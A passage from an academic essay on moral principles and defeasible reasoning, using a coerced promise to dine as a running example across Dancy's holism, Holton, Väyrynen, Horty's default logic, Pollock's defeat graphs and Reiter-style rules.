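Both formats also need an extra rule when reasons combine. The dissertation discusses an example from the philosopher Campbell Brown, in which you must choose between whiskey and water. Whiskey would make you happy, while water is healthier and cheaper. Each reason for water is weaker than the reason for whiskey, but together they are stronger. Knoks's contributory model doesn't sum the strengths of reasons, so we have to add a rule whose premise is that water is both healthy and cheap, and rank it above the whiskey rule. Without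 weights, we add the same rule and make its premise an exception to the whiskey rule. Neither format explains why these two reasons combine when other pairs may not.

The choice does matter when we revise our principles. Suppose we realise we left out a surgeon's duty to operate in an emergency. If we use weights, we add a rule for it and rank it against the rules it conflicts with, but if we use only exceptions, we have to amend every rule it defeats. Antoniou and colleagues similarly observe that priorities let people represent information more naturally, though their system could work without them.

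Even when two formats are proved equivalent, people can still disagree about which one describes a practice better. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* proves that two models of how precedents bind courts are equivalent, but still argues that courts are best thought of as gradually ranking reasons rather than making and modifying rules.

The mixed format seems best for the dinner example. It records the threat as an exception and the child as a stronger reason, so the rules show why you would owe your host an apology in the case of the child but not the threat. But the promise rule so far has only one exception, and we would still have to add fraud, release and anything else that can void a promise.

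## Whether the exceptions to a moral principle can be listed

Adding fraud and release to the promise rule may not complete the list of exceptions, and an exception can have its own exceptions. Suppose your host lent you his car without saying for how long. He now says he will take it back unless you promise to come to dinner, so you promise. You promised under threat, but he threatened only to do what he had a right to do (call this fact R). Most people would say you ought to go.

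We can test an account of exceptions against three cases:

- **P:** you promised freely, and the promise binds you.
- **P and T:** your host threatened to beat you up, and the promise does not bind you.
- **P, T and R:** your host threatened to take back his car, and the promise binds you.

The rule P : ¬T / dine gives the wrong answer in the third case, because T is true. We could patch the rule by hand, but a better account would let someone who had never thought about the car work out the answer.

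### Dancy's argument from holism

Jonathan Dancy thinks that this kind of variation counts against moral principles in general. We can set out the argument in five steps:

1. A fact that is a reason for an act in one situation may be no reason for it in another, or may even be a reason against it.
2. The difference depends on what else is true in the situation, and any reason could vary in this way.
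3. So no principles govern when a fact changes what it supports.
4. Moral principles would have to tell us what a fact supports in each situation where it holds.
5. So there are no true moral principles, or at least moral thought does not depend on them.

Steps 1 and 2 state holism. In Väyrynen's example from *Moral Generalism* (2006), having borrowed a book from you is a reason to return it to you, but it is no reason at all if you stole the book from a library. The two versions of step 5 come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. In the more cautious version, some moral principles may be true, but they are crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need.

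Atomists reject holism, while other critics accept it for the sake of argument but deny that step 3 follows. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, call the argument from holism to particularism "unsound or question-begging". Holton uses compost as an illustration in his half of a symposium with Cullity, *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002). The worms in a compost heap do best at a certain level of acidity, so adding something alkaline is good for a heap that is too acidic and bad for one that is already alkaline. The effect depends on the rest of the situation, but we can easily write down principles for compost as long as they mention both the material and the heap.

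Particularists therefore need a stronger reason for step 3. According to Berker's *Particular Reasons* (2007), they claim that there is "no cashing out in finite terms" of when a fact gives rise to a reason. The usual argument for this is what Holton calls the supersession argument. Whatever principle we propose, we can think of a further fact that would reverse its verdict. If we add that fact as an exception, we can think of another that would reverse the verdict again, and so on.

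The dinner example is easy to continue in this way. Suppose an acquaintance finds out that you are having an affair and threatens to tell your spouse unless you promise to dine with him. He may have a right to tell your spouse, so R is true, but many people would say that a promise to a blackmailer does not bind, so the exception for R needs an exception too.

A few rounds of adding exceptions do not prove that the process never ends. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object that nobody could learn morality if no finite set of principles covered it. Holton replies that children learn arithmetic, even though Gödel showed that no finite list of axioms lets us prove all the truths of arithmetic and nothing false. He admits that the parallel would need more work. In practice, a finite list too long for anyone to survey would cause much the same trouble as an endless one.

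### How general rules can produce holism

Horty (2007), in *Reasons as Defaults*, uses default logic to answer Dancy's argument. Without the formal details, we can apply his approach to the dinner with three rules:

1. If you promised to do something, that is a reason to do it.
2. If someone threatened you into promising, set rule 1 aside.
3. If the threat was only to do what that person had every right to do, set rule 2 aside.

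In the first case, only rule 1 applies, so your promise is a reason to dine. When your host threatens to beat you up, rule 2 removes rule 1, and the promise is not a reason to dine. When he threatens to take back his car, rule 3 removes rule 2, so rule 1 applies again. As holists say, the promise is a reason in some situations and not in others, but the rules are the same in all three cases. Holism alone therefore does not show that there are no principles.

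A particularist can reply that morality would need infinitely many such rules, and Horty's answer does not exclude this. The rules also give the right answer about the car only because we wrote rule 3 for that case. They give the wrong answer about the blackmailer, and we could not have worked out from them that another exception was needed. Still, they have more content than the claim that promises bind except when they do not, because that claim could not give a wrong answer about blackmail.

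Schroeder (2008), in *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting*, proposes that reasons behave holistically because claims about reasons are general claims. A partial description of the world cannot establish that all swans are white, because there may be a black one in the part left out. On Ross's view, "you ought to dine" is general in the same way, because it depends on all your reasons. Schroeder extends this to "your promise is a reason to dine". When people call something a reason, they usually mean that it is fairly weighty, and it is weighty only if nothing undercuts or weakens it.

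Schroeder's main example is about evidence. You see Tom Grabit come out of the library, pull a book from under his shirt, cackle and run off, which is a good reason to believe that Tom stole a book. Many philosophers would say that if Tom has an identical twin, what you saw is no longer a reason to believe this. But concluding that Tom was the thief would be a worse mistake if he had two identical siblings than if he had one. Schroeder infers that the twin only weakens your reason, since a second identical sibling would weaken it further. He suggests that complete undercutting is the extreme case of this weakening.

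An undercutting defeater can itself be defeated. If Tom's mother tells you that the twin is in Thailand, what you saw is a good reason again, unless you know that she is a notorious liar. The threat about the car is similar, because your host's right to the car cancels the threat's effect.

Since Schroeder explains weight in terms of correct deliberation, he takes an undercutting defeater to be a reason of the right kind to give another reason less weight. The existence of a twin is such a reason, but a $1,000 reward for ignoring what you see is not. Undercutting defeaters are themselves reasons, so their weight must be explained too. To avoid circularity, Schroeder starts from the rule that any set of reasons outweighs an empty set and explains other weights from there, assuming that the chain of undercutting defeaters eventually ends.

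Unlike Horty's three rules, this leads us to expect degrees of undercutting. But degrees cause a problem for coerced promises. Suppose you could spend the evening with either of two people, one of whom has extorted a promise from you to do so, and the reasons are otherwise equal. If that promise kept any weight, it would break the tie, and you ought to spend the evening with the extortionist. Schroeder could say that the threat reduces the weight to nothing, but his account does not specify when this happens. To get the verdict about the car, we must also already have decided that a threat of violence is a good reason to discount a promise and that a threat to reclaim one's own property is not.

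### Whether an open-ended principle says anything

Holton accepts the supersession argument but thinks people draw too strong a conclusion from it. He distinguishes two claims:

- There is one finite set of true moral principles that, together with the non-moral facts, entails every true moral verdict.
- For every true moral verdict, there is some finite set of true moral principles that, together with the non-moral facts, entails it.

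Holton rejects the first claim and accepts the second, a combination he calls "principled particularism". Under this view, we can justify each verdict by a deductive argument, though we may need new principles for new verdicts. Each argument also needs his "That's it" clause, the premise that no further principle and facts supersede those in the argument.

In the first case, "you promised, and that's it" entails that you ought to dine. When your host threatens to beat you up, "that's it" is false, because an argument that also includes the threat supersedes the short one. In the case of the car, an argument that includes both the threat and your host's right supersedes the argument about the threat, so again you ought to dine. The short argument is still unsound, even though its conclusion is true, because the principle about threats supersedes it. So if someone asks why you are going, "I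 promised" does not fully justify it. You would also have to explain why the threat makes no difference.

Holton argues that the clause makes a claim people can dispute, by pointing out a relevant fact that the argument omits, so it does not just mean "unless I turn out to be wrong". He adds that utilitarians need something similar, because a list of the pleasures and pains that each act would cause tells us what to do only if the list is complete.

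Timothy Williamson raised a subtler problem. Take the absurd principle "if you promised to do something, and that's it, you ought not to do it". A counterexample would be a promise that you ought to keep and for which "that's it" is true. But we can supersede any argument that uses this principle by adding an irrelevant fact to the correct principle, as in "if you promised and grass is green, and that's it, you ought to do it". "That's it" is then always false in the argument for the absurd conclusion, so the absurd principle has no counterexamples and counts as true. Holton answers that adding an irrelevant fact to a moral principle does not produce another moral principle, though he does not work out the details. The "that's it" clause therefore avoids triviality only if we already have some idea of which facts are relevant. It also does not help us discover the exceptions, though Holton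 never meant it as a way of reaching verdicts.

In *Prima Facie Obligations, Ceteris Paribus Laws in Moral Theory*, Pietroski (1993) sets a stricter condition on exceptions, which is that something else must explain them. He compares moral principles to scientific laws that hold ceteris paribus, or other things being equal. A ball pushed north will move north, other things being equal. The law still holds for a ball that stays put if something else explains why, such as an equal push from the other side. Pietroski calls the ceteris paribus clause a "promissory note" for such explanations. For example, when Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's laws seemed to predict, astronomers proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and they later found Neptune where they had predicted.

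In simplified form, with F for promising to do something and G for being actually obliged to do it, the principle "promises ought to be kept, other things being equal" is true if and only if:

∀x ( Fx → ( Gx or some independent factor explains why not Gx ) )

The symbol ∀x means "for every x". The formula means more than that promises bind except when they do not, because the fact that a promise does not bind cannot explain itself. The explanation should also be testable in other cases, as it was with Neptune. Threats of violence meet this test, because they also undermine consent to surgery, gifts and signatures on contracts. If threats affected only promises you would rather not keep, we should be suspicious of them as an explanation.

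Pietroski's condition allows the right verdict in all three cases, but it also allows the wrong one about the car if somebody offers a plausible explanation for it. The case of violence raises a different problem. Pietroski holds that you acquire a prima facie obligation whenever you satisfy the first part of a moral generalization, and that regret is appropriate whenever you violate such an obligation. If the first part is just "you promised", then on his view you ought to regret missing dinner with a man who threatened to beat you up.

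He could avoid this by changing the first part to "you freely promised". He asks how specific such conditions should be but leaves the question open. He could also deny that you made a real promise. He says that uttering the words can make a promise only in a "suitably serious" context, and that it can be hard to tell whether the context is serious enough when a captive promises her captors to return with a ransom. Either way, he would need to explain why the threat should be treated differently from the drowning child.

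### Why promises bind

We may be able to predict the exceptions to a moral principle if we know why it holds. Väyrynen builds this idea into the principle itself in *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* (2009). He uses "normative basis" for whatever makes a fact a reason. Applied to promises, his formula is that your having promised to do something is always a reason to do it, provided that the promise has the normative basis of the reason to keep promises. A promise is a permissible exception when, and because, it lacks that basis.

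This sounds suspiciously like saying that promises bind when they have whatever makes promises bind. Väyrynen admits that such a principle explains little until we add a view about what the basis is, but then different views have different consequences. Consider two possible bases:

| Why the promise binds | Free promise | Threat of violence | Threat to take back the car | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
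| You made a commitment without any pressure | Binds | Does not bind | Does not bind | Does not bind |
| You gave the other person a right, which he cannot get by wronging you | Binds | Does not bind | Binds | Does not bind, if blackmail wrongs you |

The first basis gives the wrong verdict about the car. It also has trouble with Väyrynen's example of someone who plans to kill a person or invade a country, where it seems permissible to threaten him into promising not to. His promise seems binding even though he made it under pressure. The second basis implies that it is binding, because threatening him to stop a murder does not wrong him.

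The second basis lets us work out verdicts about cases we have not discussed. It explains why fraud voids a promise, since your host wrongs you by deceiving you, and why he can release you from a promise, since people can usually give up their rights. It also explains what was wrong with R as a general exception. The verdict depends on whether the threat wronged you, and a person can wrong you by threatening to do something he has a right to do. In the case of the car, he does not wrong you, so R gives the right result.

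To use this basis, we have to judge whether someone has wronged you, which is a moral question. The philosopher Alan Goldman argued that principles give useful guidance only if we can state their conditions in non-moral terms, since otherwise we could just as well reason from case to case. Väyrynen replies that ordinary moral and legal reasoning uses moral terms all the time. His reply seems right here, because people who disagree about blackmail can at least discuss whether the blackmailer wrongs his victim, instead of just comparing their feelings about the case.

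In his half of the symposium, Cullity explains exceptions in a related way. He lists norms that a good person follows, such as not harming or coercing people, and uses them to explain when other considerations stop being reasons. If you promise to hurt someone, the content of the promise conflicts with the norm against harm, so the promise gives you no reason to do it. If a host coerces you into promising to have dinner, nothing is wrong with the content of the promise. To explain this exception, the norm against coercion would have to apply to how the host obtained the promise as well as to its content.

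A particularist can object that promises may bind for different reasons in different cases, so no single basis explains them all. In an example suggested by Ralph Wedgwood, some promises bind because abandoning the commitment would be irrational, and others bind because of the promisee's rights. Väyrynen answers that "promises ought to be kept" would then express two principles, each with its own basis. This answer is reasonable if we can tell the two kinds of promises apart independently, but someone who split the principle after every counterexample would never have to admit a mistake.

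Väyrynen also allows that a basis may itself have exceptions. For example, if lying is wrong because it undermines people's autonomy, there may still be no reason not to lie to someone who deserves to be deceived. So his account does not guarantee that the exceptions come to an end. A cautious particularist can accept everything he says about how to explain exceptions while denying that the explanation requires a principle.

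On this account, a moral principle can be true however often its exceptions occur. Väyrynen imagines a "Mad Max world" in which most killings are in necessary self-defence. The principle against killing could still be true there, because the same basis explains why some killings are wrong and why most are not. Similarly, a threat would still void a promise in a town where such threats were common.

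### Using a principle with an unfinished list

An open-ended clause is acceptable if we understand the point of the principle well enough to judge exceptions that are not yet on the list. This understanding can be incomplete. Dancy has said that he considers freedom of expression important but has no determinate sense of why. Väyrynen thinks someone in this position may still know that it is wrong to suppress academic work or public discussion of policy, and can judge such cases reliably. Similarly, you can know without a complete theory of promising that your host cannot gain a claim on your evening by threatening to beat you up.

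Anyone who proposes a new exception should give a reason for it that also makes sense in other cases. For example, you might say that a promise does not bind because your host got it by pretending to be dying, and that reason would apply equally to contracts and gifts. Having had a better invitation is not such a reason, because it would excuse people from almost any promise they would rather break.

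Courts routinely work with unfinished lists of exceptions. Holton suggests reading each judgment as containing an implicit "that's it", meaning that no further facts are relevant. A later court that wants to rule differently usually denies that this clause holds in its own case by pointing to a further fact, which leaves the original rule in force for cases without that fact. This approach suits case-by-case decisions, but people who need to know in advance what will count as an exception, such as criminal defendants, may be better off with a complete list, even if it occasionally gives the wrong answer.

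For the dinner, we could write: "Keep your promise, unless the other person has released you or got the promise by wronging you, for instance by fraud or a threat of violence." This leaves the list of wrongs open, but when your neighbour hears that your host threatened you, she can tell from the principle that she needs to ask what he threatened to do and whether he wronged you by making the threat.

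## Computing which reasons survive when defeaters are themselves defeated

Suppose your neighbour now knows all the relevant facts: you promised to dine with your host (P), he threatened you into promising (T), he threatened only to take back his own car (R), and a child is drowning in the canal on your way (C). The threat defeats the promise, but the host's right to his car defeats the threat, and the child's need for rescue outweighs the promise if the promise still counts as a reason. To work out which reasons survive, she needs a method that doesn't depend on the order in which she learned the facts.

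In the formats that Knoks compares, exceptions are facts, so nothing can remove an exception once it holds. In Horty's default logic, one rule can exclude another from consideration, and a third rule can then exclude the first.

### Facts, rules and scenarios

Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, works with a set of background facts (W), a set of default rules (D) and a ranking of the rules by strength. A rule X → Y lets us conclude Y from X unless something defeats the rule. The dinner needs four rules:

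- Promise rule: P → dine
- Threat rule: T → Out(promise rule)
- Rights rule: R → Out(threat rule)
- Rescue rule: C → save
- Priority: promise rule < rescue rule

Out(promise rule) means that the promise rule is out of play. It is a statement like any other, so a rule can have it as a conclusion. W contains whichever of P, T, R and C are true, and the fact that you can't both dine and save the child. The rights rule gives the wrong answer in the blackmailer case, but it is adequate for the car case.

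A scenario is any selection of rules from D. We can think of it as a guess about which rules to rely on, and with four rules there are sixteen possible guesses. Horty tests a scenario S with the following definitions:

- **Excluded:** a rule is excluded if W and the conclusions of the rules in S entail that it is out.
- **Triggered:** a rule is triggered if it is not excluded, and W and the conclusions of S entail its premise.
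- **Conflicted:** a rule is conflicted if W and the conclusions of S entail the negation of its conclusion.
- **Defeated:** a rule is defeated if some triggered rule is stronger and has a conclusion that, together with W, entails the negation of the first rule's conclusion.
- **Binding:** a rule is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

The definition of "defeated" follows Horty's 2012 book, as restated in Andersen and Rendsvig's *Believing in Default Rules*. It has to mention W because "save the child" contradicts "dine" only if W includes the fact that you can't do both.

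A scenario is stable if it contains all the rules that are binding relative to it and no others:

S = Binding(S)

Suppose P, T and R are true and there is no child. Your neighbour can check a guess as follows:

1. She guesses that she should rely on the promise rule and the rights rule. Their conclusions are "dine" and "the threat rule is out".
2. The second conclusion excludes the threat rule.
3. The promise rule and the rights rule are triggered, because P and R are true and neither rule is excluded. The rescue rule is not triggered, because C is not among the facts.
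4. Neither of the triggered rules is conflicted or defeated, so both are binding. They are the rules she guessed, so the scenario is stable.

The conclusion is that you ought to dine. If she had guessed the threat rule alone, the rights rule would have been binding but missing from her guess. If she then added the rights rule, she would have to drop the threat rule, because the rights rule excludes it.

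Stability is not always enough to justify a scenario's conclusions. Horty's example is a rule A → A with no background facts. A scenario containing only this rule is stable because the rule supplies its own premise, but it gives us no reason to believe A. Horty's stricter definition builds up the scenario from the facts, adding a rule only when the facts and the rules already added establish its premise. The four rules about the dinner don't have this problem, because all their premises are facts.

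Andersen and Rendsvig object to the requirement that a rule be triggered before it can have any effect. In their example, you have a reason to attend a wedding if your aunt Petunia goes, because you enjoy her company, and also if she stays away, because there would be no other guests. If you don't know what she will do, neither rule is triggered, and it doesn't follow in Horty's logic that you should go. Andersen and Rendsvig propose treating untriggered rules as ordinary "if … then" statements, from which it does follow. The same problem arises if you know that either a child or an old man has fallen into the canal, but not which, and you have a separate rule for rescuing each. In that case, it would be simpler to write one rule about anybody who is drowning.

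### The eight combinations

In every row of the table, you have made a promise. Each row has exactly one stable scenario, and the fourth column lists the rules in that scenario. The last column shows whether the promise counts as a reason. Following Horty, it does if the promise rule is triggered.

| T | R | C | Surviving rules | What you ought to do | Is the promise a reason to dine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
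| No | No | No | Promise | Dine | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Threat | No obligation follows | No |
| No | Yes | No | Promise, rights | Dine | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Rescue | Save the child | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Promise, rights | Dine | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Threat, rescue | Save the child | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Rights, rescue | Save the child | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Rights, rescue | Save the child | Yes |

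The two rows with R but not T make sense if we read R as "any threat the host made was within his rights", which is trivially true when he made none. They would be impossible if R required him to have made a threat.

The fifth row shows reinstatement, because the threat alone removes your obligation to dine and adding R restores it. The last row does too, although this is easier to miss because you ought to save the child with or without R. If the host threatened violence, you can save the child and owe him nothing. If he threatened only to take back his car, the promise is a reason again. Saving the child outweighs it, but you should still apologise for missing dinner.

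We can extend the chain in the blackmailer case by adding a fact B, that he wronged you by making the threat, and a rule B → Out(rights rule). The threat rule then survives and the promise is excluded again. The easiest way to evaluate a simple chain like this is to start with the last rule, which nothing excludes, and work backwards.

Nair and Horty distinguish two ways of defeating an undercutting defeater. If Rachael says that Eric is unreliable, Susan can either say that Rachael is unreliable or contradict her by saying that Eric is reliable. The rights rule is of the first kind. A rule of the second kind would be R → ¬Out(promise rule), ranked above the threat rule. It gives the same results in the table, but if the host had also lied to get the promise, we would have to rank it against the fraud rule, because the fraud rule concludes that the promise rule is out and the new rule concludes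 that it isn't. The original rights rule needs no such ranking because it removes only the threat as a defeater, not the fraud.

A rule can also be reinstated when its rebutting defeater is defeated. Suppose a lifeguard is already swimming towards the child and orders you to stay out of the water because you would get in her way. If her order excludes the rescue rule, the promise rule is no longer defeated, and you ought to go to dinner.

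### Priorities as conclusions

So far the ranking has been fixed, but people also reason about which considerations matter more. Horty handles this by allowing rules to have conclusions such as "promise rule < rescue rule". W must then include two principles. If rule A is weaker than rule B, then B is not weaker than A, and if A is weaker than B and B is weaker than C, then A is weaker than C. We test a scenario using the ranking that follows from W and the scenario's own conclusions.

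Suppose your club's code of honour ranks promises above rescues, the law ranks rescues above promises, and you accept that the law prevails over the club. This gives three more rules, which always apply:

- Club rule: rescue rule < promise rule
- Law rule: promise rule < rescue rule
- Precedence rule: club rule < law rule

If P and C are true, the only stable scenario contains the precedence rule, the law rule and the rescue rule. The precedence rule makes the law rule stronger than the club rule, so the club's ranking is defeated. The law's ranking then makes the rescue rule stronger than the promise rule, so you ought to save the child. Horty gives an example of the same form about whether Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist.

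Since rules can now change the ranking, we might try to do without "Out" and treat exclusion as a very large loss of strength. Schroeder holds a view of this kind about undercutting, and Horty once formalized it by excluding any rule whose priority falls below a threshold. Horty now objects that, on this theory, excluding a rule means excluding every weaker rule too. That sounds right in some cases, since if a mathematician is too unreliable to be trusted about a proof, so is a less reliable one. But if a captain orders you to do something, a major orders you not to, and a colonel tells you to ignore the major, you should obey the captain, even though a captain's orders carry less weight than a major's.

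The dinner is another counterexample. A friend's need for company is a weaker reason than an ordinary promise. If your host threatens to beat you up, the threat excludes your promise, but it would be absurd to conclude that it also excludes your friend's need.

Schroeder could reply that the threat changes the ranking. The coerced promise is now weaker than your friend's need, so excluding the promise doesn't also exclude the need. This reply seems fair, but it requires us to keep track of two rankings, one before the threat takes effect and one after. Horty's "Out" avoids this, and where excluding a rule should exclude every weaker one, we can add that as a background fact.

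### Pollock's graph of arguments

John Pollock approached the same problem through arguments. According to Prakken and Horty's *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, he had the idea in 1979 but did not publish it until 1987 because, as he put it, "being ignorant of AI, I did not think anyone would be interested."

In Pollock's 1987 version, we first write down all the arguments and note which ones defeat which. Every argument starts as "in" at level 0, unless one of its steps defeats another. At each later level, an argument is in if no argument that was in at the previous level defeats it. We accept an argument if it is in from some level onwards. With P, T and R true, there are three arguments:

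| Level | You promised, so you ought to dine | He threatened you, so the promise doesn't count | He was within his rights, so the threat doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | In | In | In |
| 1 | Not in | Not in | In |
| 2 | In | Not in | In |
| 3 | In | Not in | In |

The argument for dining drops out at level 1. It returns at level 2 because the argument that defeated it is also out at level 1. Nothing changes after level 2.

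In 1994, Pollock replaced the levels with a graph, described in *Justification and Defeat*. Its points are the individual steps of arguments, and its links show which steps support or defeat others. We label the steps according to these rules:

1. A step is undefeated if neither it nor any step it rests on has a defeater.
2. A step is undefeated if and only if every step it immediately rests on is undefeated and every step that defeats it is defeated.
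3. A step is defeated if and only if some step it immediately rests on is defeated or some undefeated step defeats it.

We label as many steps "defeated" or "undefeated" as we consistently can, and leave the rest blank. There may be several ways to do this, and we accept a conclusion only if it is undefeated in all of them.

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a more abstract theory in 1995. It ignores the content and structure of arguments and uses only a graph of which arguments attack which. An argument is "in" if all its attackers are out, and "out" if at least one attacker is in. Any other argument is "undecided". Dung's "grounded" labelling makes as few arguments in as possible, and the "preferred" labellings make as many in as possible. Prakken and Horty report that Pollock's 1987 method is equivalent to the grounded approach when no argument defeats itself, and that his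 1994 method is equivalent to the preferred one.

For the dinner, all these methods give the same verdicts as Horty's. But Dung's graph contains less information than our table. When a child is drowning, the argument for dining is out whether the threat was of violence or about the car, and the graph uses the same kind of arrow for the threat and for the child. To find out whether you owe your host an apology, we have to look inside the arguments to see whether the successful attack supports doing something else. Prakken and Horty point out more generally that an abstract theory is useful only together with an account of the structure of arguments.

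### A witness who calls himself unreliable

Suppose Eric tells you that he is unreliable. If you believe him, you have a reason to disregard what he says, including that statement. But disregarding it removes your reason for thinking him unreliable. Pollock uses the example of Robert, who is known to become unreliable around pink elephants and says that the elephant beside him looks pink.

Nair and Horty acknowledge that Pollock's theory covers such cases and Horty's does not. To see why, suppose your sister once made you promise to disregard all your promises to her, including that one. The rule for this promise excludes itself. On Horty's theory, no scenario is then stable, because if a scenario contains the rule, the rule is excluded and should not be there, and if a scenario leaves it out, nothing excludes it, so it is binding and should be there.

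This affects much more than your sister. A scenario has to settle every rule at once, so if we add her rule to the other four, none of the eight rows in the table has a stable scenario. We can't even conclude that you ought to save the child. If we instead accept whatever holds in every stable scenario, we have to accept every conclusion, because there is no stable scenario in which any of them fails.

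Under Pollock's 1994 method, we leave the step about your sister unlabelled and label everything else as before, so you still ought to save the child. For rules with no acceptable scenario, Horty suggests restricting which rules we may write, generalising the definition with techniques from theories of truth, or living with the problem. Living with it seems a poor choice here, since one silly promise would stop us from reaching any other moral conclusion.

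Pollock's 1987 definition mishandled arguments that defeat themselves, and his 1994 version corrected this. Prakken and Horty imagine that a witness, John, says that he is not credible and also that the suspect hit the victim. In the 1987 version, the argument that John is not credible defeats one of its own steps, so it is never in. Nothing else defeats his testimony about the suspect, so we have to accept it. In the 1994 version, the step that discredits John is blank, meaning neither defeated nor undefeated. A step is undefeated only if all its defeaters are defeated, so his testimony about the suspect is blank too, and we don't accept it.

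The 1994 version has its own oddity, which is that its verdict can depend on whether a circle of accusers has two members or three. Suppose Albert and Bob call each other unreliable, and Albert and Donald disagree about whether the suspect hit the victim. There are two labellings, one favouring each side, so we believe neither Albert nor Donald. Now suppose Albert still disagrees with Donald, but Albert calls Bob unreliable, Bob calls Carole unreliable, and Carole calls Albert unreliable. All three accusations stay blank, and we believe Donald. Pollock came to think that the number of members should not matter, and revised the theory again in 2009. Trevor Bench-Capon disagrees, arguing that an odd circle is a paradox and an even one is a dilemma.

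### Can a weak reason undercut a strong one?

A weaker reason can't outweigh a stronger one, but Pollock and Horty disagree about whether it can undercut one. Pollock required an undercutting defeater to be at least as strong as the reason it undercuts, and Horty does not. Suppose Eric says that Tweety is a bird, and Rachael, who is less reliable than Eric, says that he is unreliable. Her statement can undercut his on Horty's account but not on Pollock's.

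Pollock argued that if a belief is unjustified by one standard, it must also be unjustified by any stricter standard. Suppose Eric's statement has a strength of 9 and Rachael's has a strength of 5. Someone who accepts only reasons stronger than 4 considers both statements. If Rachael can undercut Eric, this person should not conclude that Tweety is a bird. A stricter person, who accepts only reasons stronger than 8, ignores Rachael and believes Eric. The stricter person therefore believes more, which Pollock found unacceptable. He prevented this by requiring an undercutting defeater to be at least as strong as the reason it undercuts, so that any standard that rules out the defeater also rules out the reason.

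Horty rejects the premise, using an example about jailhouse informants and different standards of legal evidence. We can fill in the details as follows. At a preliminary hearing, the court listens to almost anybody, including an informant who says that the eyewitness is a habitual liar. At the trial, the standard is higher and the court refuses to hear the informant. The eyewitness's testimony now stands, although it did not at the hearing, and nothing seems wrong with that. Richmond Thomason similarly observes in a review of Horty's book that someone who refuses to use defaults below some level of confidence may be forced to believe things that a less sceptical person could reject.

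Whether a weak defeater can defeat a moral reason depends on the respect in which it is weak. Suppose you solemnly promised a friend to give a speech at his wedding, and he tells you in passing that you needn't bother. His remark frees you, however important the promise was. It would be strange if a casual release could free you from a promised dinner but not from a promised speech. Nair and Horty make the related point that Eric and Rachael are talking about different things, so it is hard to see why their relative strength should matter.

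But suppose you have only heard from your friend's forgetful cousin that he doesn't want the speech. Her word isn't enough to justify skipping it. A release from your friend would be good enough, but she is poor evidence that he gave one. Pollock's requirement, which he proposed for belief, is more plausible for evidence of this kind.

Orders are different again, because an order to disregard another order needs enough authority behind it. If a colonel orders you to hold a bridge and a captain tells you to ignore the colonel, you should hold the bridge. Horty tentatively suggests protecting the stronger rule by adding to its conclusion that it is not out:

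- Captain's rule: the captain has spoken → Out(colonel's rule)
- Colonel's rule: the colonel has spoken → hold the bridge & ¬Out(colonel's rule)
- Priority: captain's rule < colonel's rule

The scenario containing only the colonel's rule is stable, as Horty intends, because that rule defeats the captain's. But by the definitions above, the scenario containing only the captain's rule is also stable. It excludes the colonel's rule, so the colonel's rule is not triggered and cannot defeat the captain's. We could prevent this by making it a background fact that the colonel's rule is not excluded, but then a general's order to ignore the colonel could not exclude it either.

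Pollock later gave up the idea that weaker defeaters have no effect. In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001), he calls them "diminishers" and uses lotteries to argue that they make a conclusion less justified. Suppose ticket 1 has a one in a million chance of winning. If there are nine other tickets, each with a chance of about one in nine, you can be very confident that ticket 1 will lose. If there are instead 9,999 other tickets that share the remaining chance equally, ticket 1 is no more likely to win, but every other ticket is now very unlikely to win too. Pollock thinks you are then less justified in believing that ticket 1 will lose. The rival argument, that all the others will lose and so ticket 1 will win, is still weaker, but much stronger than it was with nine other tickets.

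With a few further assumptions, Pollock derives a simple formula. If the argument for a conclusion has strength x and the only argument against it has strength y, the conclusion is justified to degree x − y, or 0 if y is at least as large as x. So if Eric's testimony has strength 9 and is contradicted by testimony of strength 5, you are justified in believing him to degree 4. This is reasonable for beliefs but doesn't carry over well to reasons for action, because if your promise to dine outweighs a friend's need for company, that need doesn't make the promise any weaker.

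### Writing undercutting into Reiter's rules

Reiter's original default logic has neither "Out" nor a ranking, but it can represent undercutting. For example, we can put ¬T in the consistency condition of the promise rule. *Justification and Defeat* treats defeaters in general this way.

Pandžić (2019), in *Reifying Default Reasons in Justification Logic*, finds two faults with rules like this. First, they don't allow reinstatement. In Pandžić's example, a strong crosswind is a reason to think a flight is delayed, unless the plane can use another runway. If the other runway turns out to be too busy, the crosswind should count again, but the rule stays blocked. Similarly, T blocks the rule about the dinner, and learning R doesn't unblock it. Second, whoever writes the rule has to anticipate every exception, and there may be infinitely many.

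We could change ¬T to ¬(T & ¬R), but then we would have to change it again for the blackmailer. A better repair uses a correspondence described in *On resolving conflicts between arguments* (2022). Instead of listing exceptions, we give each rule a marker meaning that nothing is wrong with it, and let other rules deny the marker:

- Promise rule: P : dine & ok₁ / dine
- Threat rule: T : ok₂ / ¬ok₁
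- Rights rule: R : ok₃ / ¬ok₂

If P, T and R are all true, the rights rule yields ¬ok₂. This blocks the threat rule, so nothing denies ok₁, and the promise rule applies again. We can add an exception for fraud later without changing the promise rule. Pandžić's two objections therefore apply to listing the exceptions as facts, not to everything one can write in Reiter's format. The markers in effect do the same job as Horty's "Out".

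We still lose the ranking. We could make the child prevail over the dinner with a rule that lets C deny ok₁, but we represented the threat the same way. The rules would then give the right verdict but no longer show that you owe your host an apology after saving the child. A rule that denies its own marker also leaves Reiter's logic with no acceptable set of conclusions, as your promise to your sister did.

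## Resolving conflicts: priorities, weights and ties

Once we have set aside the undercut reasons, the remaining reasons may still support different acts. Before comparing them, we should check that you can't do everything they support. Perhaps you could pull the child out of the canal, telephone your host and arrive an hour late. Nair and Horty point out that answering this question may itself require weighing reasons, for instance if two people disagree about whether the last tram has gone. We have to answer it first, because otherwise somebody could decide that you ought to do both things, and then argue that both must be possible because nobody ought to do the impossible.

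### Where priorities come from

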